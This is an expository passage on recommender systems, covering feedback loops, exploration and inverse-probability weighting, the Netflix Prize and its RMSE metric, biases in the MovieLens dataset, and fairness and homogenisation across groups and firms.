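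To measure similarity, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the system considered most alike, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 33%. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers calculated how far the overlap exceeded what ideal recommendations would produce.

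When each recommender was trained only once, after 50 steps, users' choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When each was trained after ten steps and retrained at each of the next 90, every recommender except the random one made users' choices more similar than their preferences justified. This excess similarity kept growing, with no matching gain in the value users got. Among randomly paired users, ranking by popularity increased similarity most and ranking by attributes increased it least.

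The users who lost the most value relative to ideal recommendations were generally those whose choices had converged most on their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these users may have minority tastes, which a small set of numbers describes poorly.

The comparison between the two training schedules does not isolate the effect of retraining. The recommenders that trained once had 50 steps of data from before any recommendations, and the others had only ten, so some of the difference may come from starting with less data. The paper gives no percentages for these effects, and percentages from 100 simulated users would be weak evidence about a real service. The paper does show that the loop can make users' behaviour converge while their preferences stay the same.

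### Why a platform may never look for niche tastes

In that simulation, minority users suffer because the system misjudges them. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) show in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that a platform maximising engagement may have no reason to find out what minority users like.

The platform shows two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth V to everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is zero. If 1% of users are niche fans, those fans value a niche item at 99. The value of each item also varies randomly, so people don't always make the same choice.

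A visit counts as engagement if the user picks anything. When V = 1, two popular items engage a user 84% of the time. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers this to 76% for most users and raises it to almost 100% for fans of that item, but that is a gain of only 16 points for a few people. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item. The problem is that the measure counts a fan's choice of an item worth 99 the same as a choice of an item worth 1.

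The researchers propose showing one popular item and one niche item at first. If the user's choices suggest they are less likely to be a fan than initially estimated, the platform goes back to showing two popular items. With V = 1, 91% of ordinary users ignore the niche item on their first visit and never see another, so the loss is brief. Fans benefit on every later visit. For a platform that values each visit at 99% of the one before, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53%.

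Besbes and colleagues also derive a bound. As fans become very rare and the platform gives future visits nearly the same weight as present ones, the relative gain in utility approaches

1 / ln(1 + 2e^V), which is at least 1/(V + 1) when V is at least 1/3.

For V = 1, the bound guarantees a gain of 50%, and the exact figure is 54%.

The size of this gain depends heavily on the assumption that niche items have an average value of zero, however few fans they have. The fewer fans there are, the more each must value these items, so the whole gain comes from a tiny minority who value them extremely highly. If 1% of users valued niche items at 10 instead of 99, the average gain would be about 4%. The argument that engagement hides strong preferences would still hold, but the case for exploring would rest more on fairness to those users than on the average gain.

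*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models how users can correct a platform's recommendations. In the model, a platform that explores too little discards the minority's preferences when it simplifies its data, and recommends popular items to everyone. Majority users can correct this by deliberately engaging with a niche item, enough for the system to detect but not so much that it misclassifies them as niche fans. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had tried to influence other people's feeds by interacting with content or avoiding it.

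### When producers adapt

The models so far hold the items fixed, but publishers and sellers also adapt their items to what ranks well. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this over 20 rounds for six kinds of document, including product descriptions, news and debate. In each round, a language model ranked the documents that answered each query. A statistical model then identified the five features, such as length or the number of quotations, that best distinguished the top 10% from the rest. A second language model rewrote about 29% of the other documents to match the top 10% on those features before the next round.

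A third language model judged the documents' accuracy, completeness and usefulness. In all six domains, resemblance to the winners became less correlated with this judged quality. The correlation fell by 0.068 on average, and for news it fell from 0.164 to 0.060. When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen features as the target, the correlation fell by only 0.036 for news, and it hardly changed or rose slightly for products and debate. Rewriting alone therefore does not explain most of the decline.

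This is a mild form of adversarial Goodhart. The correlations were already weak, and quality stayed about the same in several domains and rose for products. Documents became hardly any more alike, although the "H" in CHASE stands for homogenization. The ranker stayed fixed and was never trained on clicks, so the experiment covers only the producers' half of the feedback loop. A recommender retrained on clicks might reward new features as old ones lost their value, or it might reinforce the producers' tricks.

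### Showing some items at random

The most direct correction is to show people some items chosen at random. Each time Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, generates a list, it has a small fixed probability of adding one video picked at random from the whole pool, at a random position. These insertions run permanently, and Kuaishou logs the responses to them separately (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *ConAlign*, 2026). In the invented example, song B would eventually get some plays this way, and the service would discover its mistake.

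Showing items at random also allows fairer tests of new rankings. *ACT* (2025) describes a system that shows two random candidates in prominent positions on a small fraction of requests. Engineers can then check whether people responded well to the candidate that a proposed ranking would have placed higher. Because the candidates are random, this test doesn't favour the ranking that produced the rest of the log.

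Random insertions give people worse recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that making all of Netflix's recommendations random would reduce engagement by 16%. If the loss were proportional, making 1% of them random would reduce it by about 0.16%. Random insertions also provide little data on each video. A service that makes a million random insertions a day from a pool of a million videos inserts each one about once a day, so a video with a 5% click rate would get about one click from them every 20 days.

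Outsiders rarely get such data. KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou, is an exception. *When Category Means Move* (2026) counts 893,793 random insertions for 26,998 users in one version of the dataset. That version does not record where in the list a video appeared or which video it replaced, so researchers cannot use it to measure position bias directly.

Platforms can reduce the downside of exploration by exploring more selectively. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on a very large short-video platform, where a system reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos similar to those the viewer had watched before. Cristos Goodrow, who led YouTube's move to watch time, co-wrote the paper. An ordinary A/B test would have missed much of the benefit, because a video that found an audience through one group of users would then have spread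 to the other group. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group saw only its own share.

Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost its reserved slots and competed normally. The system still increased by 48% the number of videos that went on to receive 10,000 more positive responses within three months, and by 54% the number that received 10 million. Many videos with wide appeal had evidently gone unnoticed. However, reserved slots are less useful than random ones for measuring bias, because the system still chooses which new videos each person sees.

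### Weighting the records

A platform can also correct the log it already has. Suppose 80 of 100 fans of a genre would like an item, as would 20 of 100 other people, so the true approval rate is 50%. The system shows the item to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others, and within each group, who sees it is unrelated to who would like it.

| | Fans | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who see the item | 90 | 10 | 100 |
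| People who see it and like it | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Weight of each record | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.1 = 10 | |
| Weighted number of people | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Weighted number of likes | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The raw log shows 74 likes from 100 people, or 74% approval. Inverse-probability weighting weights each record by one divided by its chance of being in the log. Each of the ten non-fans then counts as ten people, and each fan as slightly more than one. The weighted log has 100 likes from 200 people, which recovers the true approval rate of 50%. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied this method to training and testing recommenders.

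Weighting avoids showing users random recommendations, but it makes estimates less precise. If three of the ten others happen to like the item instead of two, the estimate rises from 50% to 55%, while one extra like from a fan moves it by about half a percentage point. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that a few records with very large weights can dominate a result.

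Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The 100 records in the example provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) reports that in one public log from a system that adapted to users' responses, the effective size was 5.17% of the actual size. In a comparable log of random displays, the two sizes were equal.

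The method also depends on knowing the probabilities. If engineers believe that the system showed the item to 20% of the others when the true figure is 10%, each of those records gets a weight of 5 and the estimate is 60%. If the system never showed the item to the others, there are no records from them to weight, and the estimate is the fans' 80%. Weighting therefore works best alongside some random display, which gives every item a known chance of appearing.

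Zhang and colleagues tested weighting with estimated probabilities on three datasets that include responses to randomly chosen items. On those responses, the weighted model ranked items more accurately than an uncorrected model in one dataset, slightly less accurately in the second and clearly less accurately in the third. It was no better than the uncorrected model on the ordinary logs in any of the datasets.

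### Corrections on live services

Zhang and colleagues' method uses Kuaishou's random insertions and trains two linked models. One learns from the ordinary log. The other learns from responses to the random insertions and borrows from the first only where the first predicts better. In a live test on 10% of traffic, daily users rose by 0.069% and the number of interests per person rose by 0.097%. An interest was a category in which someone had responded well to enough videos in a week. Both changes were statistically significant, and watch time did not fall measurably. Gains this small can matter to a very large service, but they come from the whole method, so they do not show how much the random data contributed.

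In *Baseline and Incremental*, Instagram engineers Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether a correction should remove popularity and habit at all. They found that the app's prediction of whether a viewer will like a post correlates at 0.69 with how often that viewer likes posts in general, so much of the prediction describes the viewer and not the post. But a person who likes many posts may enjoy them, and a widely loved post may deserve its reach. The engineers kept the original prediction in the ranking score and added a separate term for how far the post exceeded what they would expect from that viewer, the post's history or the other candidates at that moment.

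The engineers tested six of these added terms on live traffic for a week, comparing versions with the original term, the added term, both or neither. Using both gave a better result than using either alone in 11 of 13 comparisons, although not all of the differences were statistically significant. Compared with using neither, the original term alone raised sharing of posts outside Instagram by 31%, the added term alone by 44%, and both together by 59%. The engineers did not re-tune the weights for the versions with a single term, so a well-tuned version of either might have come closer to the result for both.

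### Do recommenders always narrow what people consume?

"Narrowing" can refer to one person's choices or to everyone's combined, and a recommender can narrow one while broadening the other. If three people each watch a different genre and nothing else, each has narrow habits, but the group covers three genres. If all three watch the same three hit films from different genres, each has varied habits, but the group watches only three films.

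Zielnicki and colleagues examined the combined kind at Netflix, where most of them worked. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million US users and about 7,000 titles, then used it to predict what would happen under other recommenders. To check the model, they ran an experiment that showed some types of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of which titles viewers would switch to correlated with the results at 0.86.

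The study measured concentration by squaring each title's share of viewing and adding the squares. Ten titles with 10% of viewing each give 0.10, whereas one title with half the viewing and nine that split the rest equally give 0.28.

| Replacement for Netflix's current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
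| Basic matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Netflix's system concentrates viewing only slightly more than random recommendations would, and much less than popularity ranking or matrix factorisation would. This contradicts the claim that recommenders always narrow consumption. It agrees on one point with Chaney and colleagues, whose simulated users also became too similar under those two simpler methods. The Netflix result depends on the measure, though. The Gini coefficient, which compares the shares of all titles and gives less weight to the biggest hits, changed by about 1% or less in every case.

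The model also estimates people's tastes from their past viewing, which Netflix's recommendations helped to shape. If years of recommendations had narrowed those tastes, a simulated switch to random titles would not reverse the narrowing, and the simulation would understate the current system's harm. The study does not report how varied each person's viewing was.

In a live test on Kuaishou, correcting for the loop broadened people's interests, which suggests that ordinary training had narrowed them, but the change was less than a tenth of a percent. The reserved slots that Su and colleagues tested live had a far larger effect on which videos found an audience. On this evidence, the loop may harm new and little-known producers more than it harms the variety an ordinary viewer sees.

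## The Netflix Prize and MovieLens: one dataset and one accuracy score

Most academic researchers can't test a new recommender on viewers, as Netflix can, so they compare methods on public collections of old ratings. From 2006 to 2009, thousands of teams competed on the same collection and the same accuracy score, because Netflix had promised $1 million to a team that beat its own system by 10%.

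### The contest

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post, and customers rated films from one to five stars. The company released about 100 million of these ratings, given by 480,189 customers to 17,770 films. The average customer had rated only about 200 films, so a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film would be about 99% empty (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012, *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*).

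Netflix kept back another 2.8 million ratings. It told the teams who had rated which film and when, and they had to predict the number of stars. Netflix scored them by root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

Each e is the difference between a predicted rating and the real one. For example, a method might predict 4, 3 and 3 stars for films that a customer rated 5, 3 and 1. The errors are 1, 0 and 2, their squares add up to 5, and the RMSE is √(5/3), or 1.29 stars. Because the errors are squared, the one large miss accounts for four fifths of that sum.

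| Method | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Random predictions | 1.95 |
| Each film's average rating | 1.054 |
| Cinematch, Netflix's own system | 0.9525 |
| Target for the prize | 0.8572 |
| Winning entry | 0.8567 |

Slee (2007) pointed out during the contest that the realistic range of scores was narrow. Predicting each film's average rating, which ignores the customer's tastes, came within about 0.2 stars of the score needed to win the prize.

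Teams could see their score on half of the hidden ratings, while the other half decided the winner, and only the judges knew which ratings were in which half. A team that tuned its method to quirks of the first half would have gained nothing on the second. This split guarded well against entries that won by luck on particular ratings, but a team could still predict ratings well without helping anybody choose a film.

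The team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the Netflix Prize in September 2009. A rival, The Ensemble, had the same score but lost because it submitted 20 minutes later, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won*.

### What Netflix used and what it left out

Netflix never used the final entry that won its $1 million prize, as people often say, but it did use two algorithms from earlier in the contest. Xavier Amatriain wrote in *Big & Personal*, while working at Netflix, that after a year the leading team had cut the error by 8.43%, using 107 algorithms and more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix took the two best, matrix factorisation and a restricted Boltzmann machine, which is a simple kind of neural network. Blended, they had an RMSE of 0.88, about three quarters of the way from Cinematch's score to the target.

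Engineers still had to adapt the two algorithms to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to update as customers rated more films. Netflix then put them into its live system, where they were still running in 2013.

The final entry blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the new methods in it and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Going from 0.88 to the winning score reduced the error by only 0.023 stars. Amatriain adds that people rate inconsistently, which limits the accuracy of any method, and that the prize target was fairly close to this limit.

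Netflix had also begun streaming in 2007, a year after the contest opened. According to a company blog post quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won*, DVD customers picked films days before watching them, and picked carefully because exchanging a disc took more than a day. Streaming viewers want something to watch immediately and can sample several videos before settling on one. Netflix can also see whether they finish it. According to *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), a star rating had been the main sign that a DVD customer had watched a film at all.

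Predicted star ratings were therefore a sensible proxy in 2006, but they became a worse one because the service changed, without anyone needing to game the score.

Netflix went on to use the predicted rating as one input among many. Amatriain gives a basic version of the newer ranking:

score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

Netflix learned the weights from what members had played. An obscure documentary with a predicted 4.8 stars could now rank below a popular comedy with 4.0. Netflix later replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

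By 2015 Netflix was choosing between algorithms with A/B tests that ran for two to six months and measured viewing hours and cancellations. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculate that if about half of the members in a test keep their subscriptions, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points in that share takes about 2 million members for each version. Engineers therefore shortlist algorithms by checking how well each would have predicted past viewing. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt admit that these checks predict A/B test results less well than they would like, partly because members might have played different titles if the system had recommended them.

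### Why a low error can still give a poor list

RMSE measures error only on the ratings that people gave. Koren and Bell, two members of the winning team, point out in their survey of rating-prediction methods that people don't choose films to rate at random. The team took advantage of this in one of its models, which, according to Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009), used which films a customer had rated and ignored the number of stars.

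In a hypothetical group of 100 customers, ten like horror. Those ten watch a horror film and give it five stars. The other 90 avoid it but would have given it two. A method that predicts five stars for everybody has an RMSE of zero on the ten actual ratings, but its RMSE across all 100 customers would be 2.85. It would also recommend the film to 90 people who would dislike it.

The contest did not test for this mistake, because Netflix told the teams that the customer had rated each film whose rating they had to predict. A working recommender has to predict whether somebody would want to watch the film at all.

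A method with a low error can also order a list badly, even if the customer has rated every film on it. In this invented example, Method X has less than half the error of Method Y but puts the wrong film first.

| | Real rating | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Film B | 4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Film C | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| RMSE | | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Top recommendation | | Film B | Film A |

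RMSE weights accuracy on Film C, which the customer will never see recommended, the same as accuracy on the films at the top. This was a common complaint by 2012. Amatriain, Castells and colleagues wrote in their introduction to a workshop on evaluation that users receive lists rather than rating values, so researchers should measure how good the selection is.

### The 2010 experiment

During the contest, Yehuda Koren argued on its forum that reducing RMSE by as little as 1% made a significant difference to a user's top ten films. He later helped test how far lower error improves such lists. *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* (Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin, 2010) compared methods by the quality of their top recommendations.

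Their test mixes a film that a user gave five stars with 1,000 films the user has not rated. The method ranks all 1,001 and scores a hit if the five-star film comes near the top, for instance in the first ten. A random ranking would put that film in the first ten about 1% of the time.

Methods with a lower RMSE often did no better on this test. Ranking films by popularity, with no personalisation, beat some common methods and almost matched some sophisticated ones. The best results came from two simple methods that Cremonesi and colleagues introduced. One of them, PureSVD, fills in every missing rating with a zero before it looks for patterns. Its outputs are useless as predictions of star ratings, so it would have scored badly in a contest judged by RMSE. But the zeros let it learn from which films people had left unrated, whereas RMSE is calculated only on films they rated.

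This is good evidence that the two accuracy measures can rank methods differently, but weaker evidence about which method users would prefer. The test counts all 1,000 unrated films as wrong answers, although the user might love some of them. It also favours popular films, which get the most ratings and so are most often the film to find. Cremonesi and colleagues found that a handful of very popular films could distort the results, and advised researchers to choose test ratings with this in mind.

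### How MovieLens collects its ratings

MovieLens is a free film-recommendation site that GroupLens, a research lab at the University of Minnesota, has run since 1997. The lab publishes users' ratings for other researchers. In *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023) call these ratings arguably the most widely used test dataset in recommender research and examine how the site produces them.

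A new MovieLens user divides points among groups of films, which gives the site a rough idea of their tastes. The site then offers films from a small pool of mostly well-known ones, and the user must rate 15 before using the full system. After that, a recommender fills each page with films to rate, and the user's ratings influence the next page. The recommender also gives popular films a small advantage.

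Fan and colleagues analysed 4.2 million ratings from 24,812 users, each of whom gave all their ratings between 2015 and 2018. The median user rated 98 films, yet 49% of users finished within a day and 86% within five days, so they were evidently rating films from memory. The order of their ratings is therefore poor evidence of when they watched the films, but it reflects the order in which MovieLens offered them.

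This matters for models that use the order of a person's past choices to predict the next one. Fan and colleagues hid each user's last rating and measured how often three such models placed that film in their top ten. They then shuffled the earlier ratings and retrained the models.

| Model | Hits, original order | Hits, shuffled order | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 10.3% | 6.0% | 42% |
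| TiSASRec | 13.8% | 7.2% | 48% |
| Caser | 7.1% | 3.4% | 52% |

They conclude that these models do well on MovieLens mainly because they pick up traces of the site's own recommender. The drop after shuffling does not prove this by itself, because shuffling would also hurt a model that had learned real habits, such as watching a sequel after the original. But nobody watches dozens of films in a day, so habits are unlikely to explain most of the drop. Users' tastes also seemed fairly steady. About 90% of a user's first 15 films came from three favourite genres, as did more than 70% of the last 15.

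A researcher who chooses the model with the best MovieLens score may therefore be choosing the one that best imitates MovieLens. Fan and colleagues doubt that such a model would do as well for a shop, because a shopper spends money, often on a kind of product they know little about, whereas rating a film from memory costs nothing. They did not test this. Their experiments used only MovieLens ratings, so they do not show how much accuracy a model would lose elsewhere.

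### Why researchers keep using the same data

Many other areas of machine learning depend on a few datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets researchers used from 2015 to 2020. They measured how concentrated that use was with the Gini index, which is 0 when every dataset gets equal use and approaches 1 when one dataset out of many gets nearly all of it.

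The index is the average difference in use between two datasets drawn at random (the same one may be drawn twice), divided by twice the average use. If four datasets each appear in 25 of 100 papers, every difference is zero and so is the index. If one appears in 85 papers and the other three in 5 each, the average difference is 30 and the average use is 25, so the index is 30/50 = 0.6.

Koch and colleagues found that research communities had concentrated on fewer datasets over time, and that a few elite institutions had produced many of the most used ones. The study covered machine learning in general, so it does not show how much recommender research depends on MovieLens.

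Privacy is one reason recommender researchers have few alternative datasets. In 2007 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified some of the anonymous customers in the Netflix data by matching their ratings with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. Netflix planned a second contest using customers' ages, genders and postcodes, but cancelled it in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission.

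Heavy use also makes a dataset less trustworthy as a test. If a hundred teams each try ten versions of a method on the same ratings, the best of the thousand scores will be partly due to luck. Netflix could check for this with the hidden half of its test data. Researchers who download MovieLens get all the ratings, so they can choose their own test set and test against it as often as they like.

### The case for a shared test

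A shared test still has advantages. Amatriain credits the contest's clear definition of the problem for letting thousands of teams work on it. One participant, Simon Funk, wrote a blog post describing a practical way to run matrix factorisation on very large datasets, and other teams could judge its value from a single number. Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, compared the total hours worked with the prize money and reckoned the company was getting PhDs "for a dollar an hour".

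Without a common test, it is hard to tell whether a new method is better. *When Newer is Not Better* (2023) attributes much of the difficulty in replicating results to differences between papers in data splits, measures and tasks. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work by Ferrari Dacrema and others, who could not reproduce many published results and found that simpler methods beat some of the newer ones. When tuned as carefully as newer methods, linear models and matrix factorisation still do consistently well on commonly used datasets of modest size.

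Researchers can keep these advantages and use more than one dataset or measure, provided that everybody uses the same ones. *GAPfm* (2013) shows why several measures help. It compared Koren's SVD++, a refinement of matrix factorisation, with plain popularity ranking. SVD++ was slightly better by the share of good items in the top five, but worse on two measures that also depended on how good each item was and how high it appeared. Researchers who reported only one of the three measures could therefore have concluded that either method was better, depending on which measure they chose.

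Testing on more datasets helps only if the datasets have different faults. Nikolakopoulos, Kalantzis and colleagues (2015) tested their method, EigenRec, on both MovieLens and Yahoo ratings. Using both protects against a result that depends on one site, but both datasets contain only what people chose to rate, so they could share the error in the horror example. A dataset of responses to randomly chosen items, such as KuaiRand, would be more likely to expose that error. A shop's purchase records would test whether a method still works when people pay for what they choose.

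## Whether more varied training data reduces bias

A method that does well on both MovieLens and a shop's purchase records has passed a harder test than one that does well on MovieLens alone. Many people expect a similar benefit from varied training data, and they usually have one of two aims.

Some people want more varied training data to reduce errors for groups that existing data covers poorly. A music service that has learned mainly from men might recommend better songs to women if it had more of their listening histories. Others want varied data to keep many organisations from failing the same people, which could happen if they all trained on the same records. These aims can conflict. A single dataset that covered everybody would help with uneven errors, but if every organisation used it, their systems would all share its remaining faults.

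### Who gets worse recommendations

*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) compared how accurately recommenders served users of different ages and genders in a film dataset and a music dataset. Accuracy differed between groups in both, but the smaller groups did not always get the worse recommendations, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the differences.

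An overall accuracy score can hide these differences. According to *The demographics of cool*, an earlier study, several methods raised overall accuracy by serving the dominant groups better, without improving results for anyone else. If 80% of users are men and a new method raises their average score from 0.30 to 0.35 while the average for women stays at 0.25, the overall score rises from 0.29 to 0.33. A researcher who reported only the overall score would call that an improvement for users in general.

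A replication, *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021), again found differences by age and gender, with worse recommendations for women and older users. Recommendations were better for people from countries with many users in the data. How much a person had used the service strongly predicted accuracy, so the number of people in a group may be a poor measure of how well the data covers that group. For example, if a dataset has 500 men with 200 songs each and 500 women with 50 songs each, women are half of the people but supply only a fifth of the records.

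### Copying women's listening histories

A simple way to balance a dataset is to repeat the records of the smaller group. *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain* (Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues, 2021) tests this on listening records from Last.fm. About 78% of the users in the experiment were men. The researchers duplicated women's complete listening histories in the training data until the two groups were equal, so each woman's history appeared about three and a half times on average.

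They then hid a fifth of the songs each test user had played and had six methods each recommend ten songs. A hidden song earns 1 point if it is recommended first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, and progressively less further down the list. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

| Method | Women's score, original data | Women's score, balanced data | Men's lead, original data | Men's lead, balanced data |
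|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM (a linear model) | 0.315 | 0.312 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| ItemKNN (similar songs) | 0.259 | 0.250 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| ALS (matrix factorisation) | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| MultiVAE (neural network) | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| BPR (matrix factorisation) | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Most popular songs | 0.049 | 0.051 | −0.004 | −0.007 |

Balancing barely changed the gap. Where the gap shrank, women's scores fell slightly and men's fell more, a mild case of the levelling down that researchers saw in Meta's housing adverts. Melchiorre and colleagues still consider the small reductions worthwhile because overall accuracy did not fall significantly for SLIM, ALS or BPR.

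The more accurate methods tended to have larger gaps. Recommending the most popular songs to everybody had the smallest gap on the original data, and that gap favoured women, but women's score was 0.049, compared with 0.315 under SLIM. A service that chose its method by the gap alone would give both groups much worse recommendations.

Copying a woman's listening history gives it more weight in training but adds no songs she hadn't already played. The experiment is therefore good evidence against copying as a remedy, but weak evidence about recruiting more women, because their histories would contain new listening data.

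### Three sources of unequal error

Whether new records would help depends on why the errors are unequal. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's average prediction error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Variance is the error that comes from which records happened to be in the training data, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. Bias, in this formula, is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of models trained on many different datasets, usually because the model is too simple to fit the group. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the information available.

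In this invented example, a film service predicts ratings for two age groups, and the figures are squared errors.

| | Younger users | Older users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Bias | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 |

If variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, tripling the number of older users would cut their variance to 0.15 and the gap to 0.20. This would close most of the gap without making predictions worse for younger users. The rest comes from differences in noise and bias, which more records of the same kind would not reduce.

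A more flexible model might reduce the bias, but reducing noise requires a new measurement. If many older users share an account with their grandchildren, for example, their histories mix two people's tastes. Asking who is watching would separate them, while collecting more mixed histories would not. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can make the groups' expected errors equal without more information, unless it accepts more bias or variance than the best possible model would have.

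To estimate the value of more data before paying for it, they train a model on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to each group's error:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of records. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is what would remain with unlimited data from the same source.

One experiment used 32,561 census records to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the women who did and 39% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced this gap by 40%, but the fitted curves suggest that about 4 percentage points would remain however many records were added. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11% of the lower-earning men and 3% of the lower-earning women. Unlimited data would leave that gap roughly unchanged, at about 8 points.

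Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. The gap was much smaller in other occupations, where the model missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available information explains male managers' pay better than female managers', and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help reduce the gap.

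Their other two tests had different results. When they predicted ratings from the text of book reviews, the mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. They estimate that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the difference entirely. When they predicted deaths in intensive care, some gaps between ethnic groups shrank with more data. Yet Hispanic patients, only 3.4% of the total, had the lowest error, lower than white patients, who were 71%. As with Ekstrand and colleagues' users, group size did not reliably indicate who got the worst predictions.

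None of these three tests involved a recommender, although predicting a rating from a review is a similar task. The split into bias, variance and noise is also hard to measure. Engineers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise and bias are defined relative to the best possible model. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers usually don't have that model. A curve fitted to errors at realistic sample sizes may also poorly estimate where those errors will level off.

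### Why two firms may want different rankings

The case for keeping datasets separate starts from a different problem. Each organisation's predictions may be accurate, but all of them make the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model shows how a more accurate shared algorithm can still lower the quality of hiring. In the model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

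Suppose there are three candidates. A is worth 10 to either firm, B is worth 6 and C is worth nothing. Each firm's own recruiter puts A first half of the time and B first the other half, and puts C second 40% of the time, whoever is first. An algorithm does better on both counts, putting A first 75% of the time and C second only 30% of the time. The two recruiters make their lists independently, but firms that use the algorithm get the same list.

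The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 7.20 | 6.80 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.98 | 6.95 |

A firm gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both firms adopt it, each gets 6.95, less than the 7.20 each would get if both used their own recruiters.

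The firm that hires second bears the loss. When both firms use the algorithm, the first always takes the second's favourite, and 30% of the time the next name on the list is C. Separate recruiters have different favourites half of the time, and then the firms hire A and B. The second firm hires C only if the recruiters agree on a favourite and the second firm's recruiter ranks C next, which happens 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4).

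If the algorithm were accurate enough to put C second less than about 23% of the time, both firms would do better by sharing it. Independence has some value, but a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh it.

This result applies to hiring and doesn't carry over to recommenders, because two streaming services can recommend the same film. It also concerns firms that share a finished ranking. Firms that share only their training data can still build different models from it, and the effect of doing so needs to be tested by experiment.

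### Measuring how often everyone fails the same person

Bommasani and colleagues devised a measure for such experiments, the homogenisation ratio:

ratio = share of people whom every organisation fails ÷ share expected if failures were independent

Suppose three firms each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, all three would reject the same 0.8% of applicants, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If the observed share is 4%, the ratio of observed to expected is 5. A ratio of 1 means the firms' rejections overlap no more than they would by chance.

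Dividing by the expected share keeps inaccurate systems from looking homogeneous just because they fail many people. But the highest possible ratio still depends on the failure rate, so ratios are hard to compare between systems with different failure rates. For example, three identical systems have a ratio of 25 if they reject 20% of applicants and 100 if they reject 10%. A ratio above 1 also does not prove that sharing caused the overlap, because some people are hard for any system to judge.

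Bommasani and colleagues isolated the effect of shared data by training two or three models on either the same records or separate records from the same source. One test used 1,000 German credit contracts to predict whether a loan was good and whether it was for more than 2,000. Another used US census data to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The researchers counted a wrong prediction as a failure.

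Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records did. Error rates were almost identical in both cases, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the difference. There were exceptions, including cases where models trained on separate records failed the same people just as often or more, and the difference shrank as the datasets grew.

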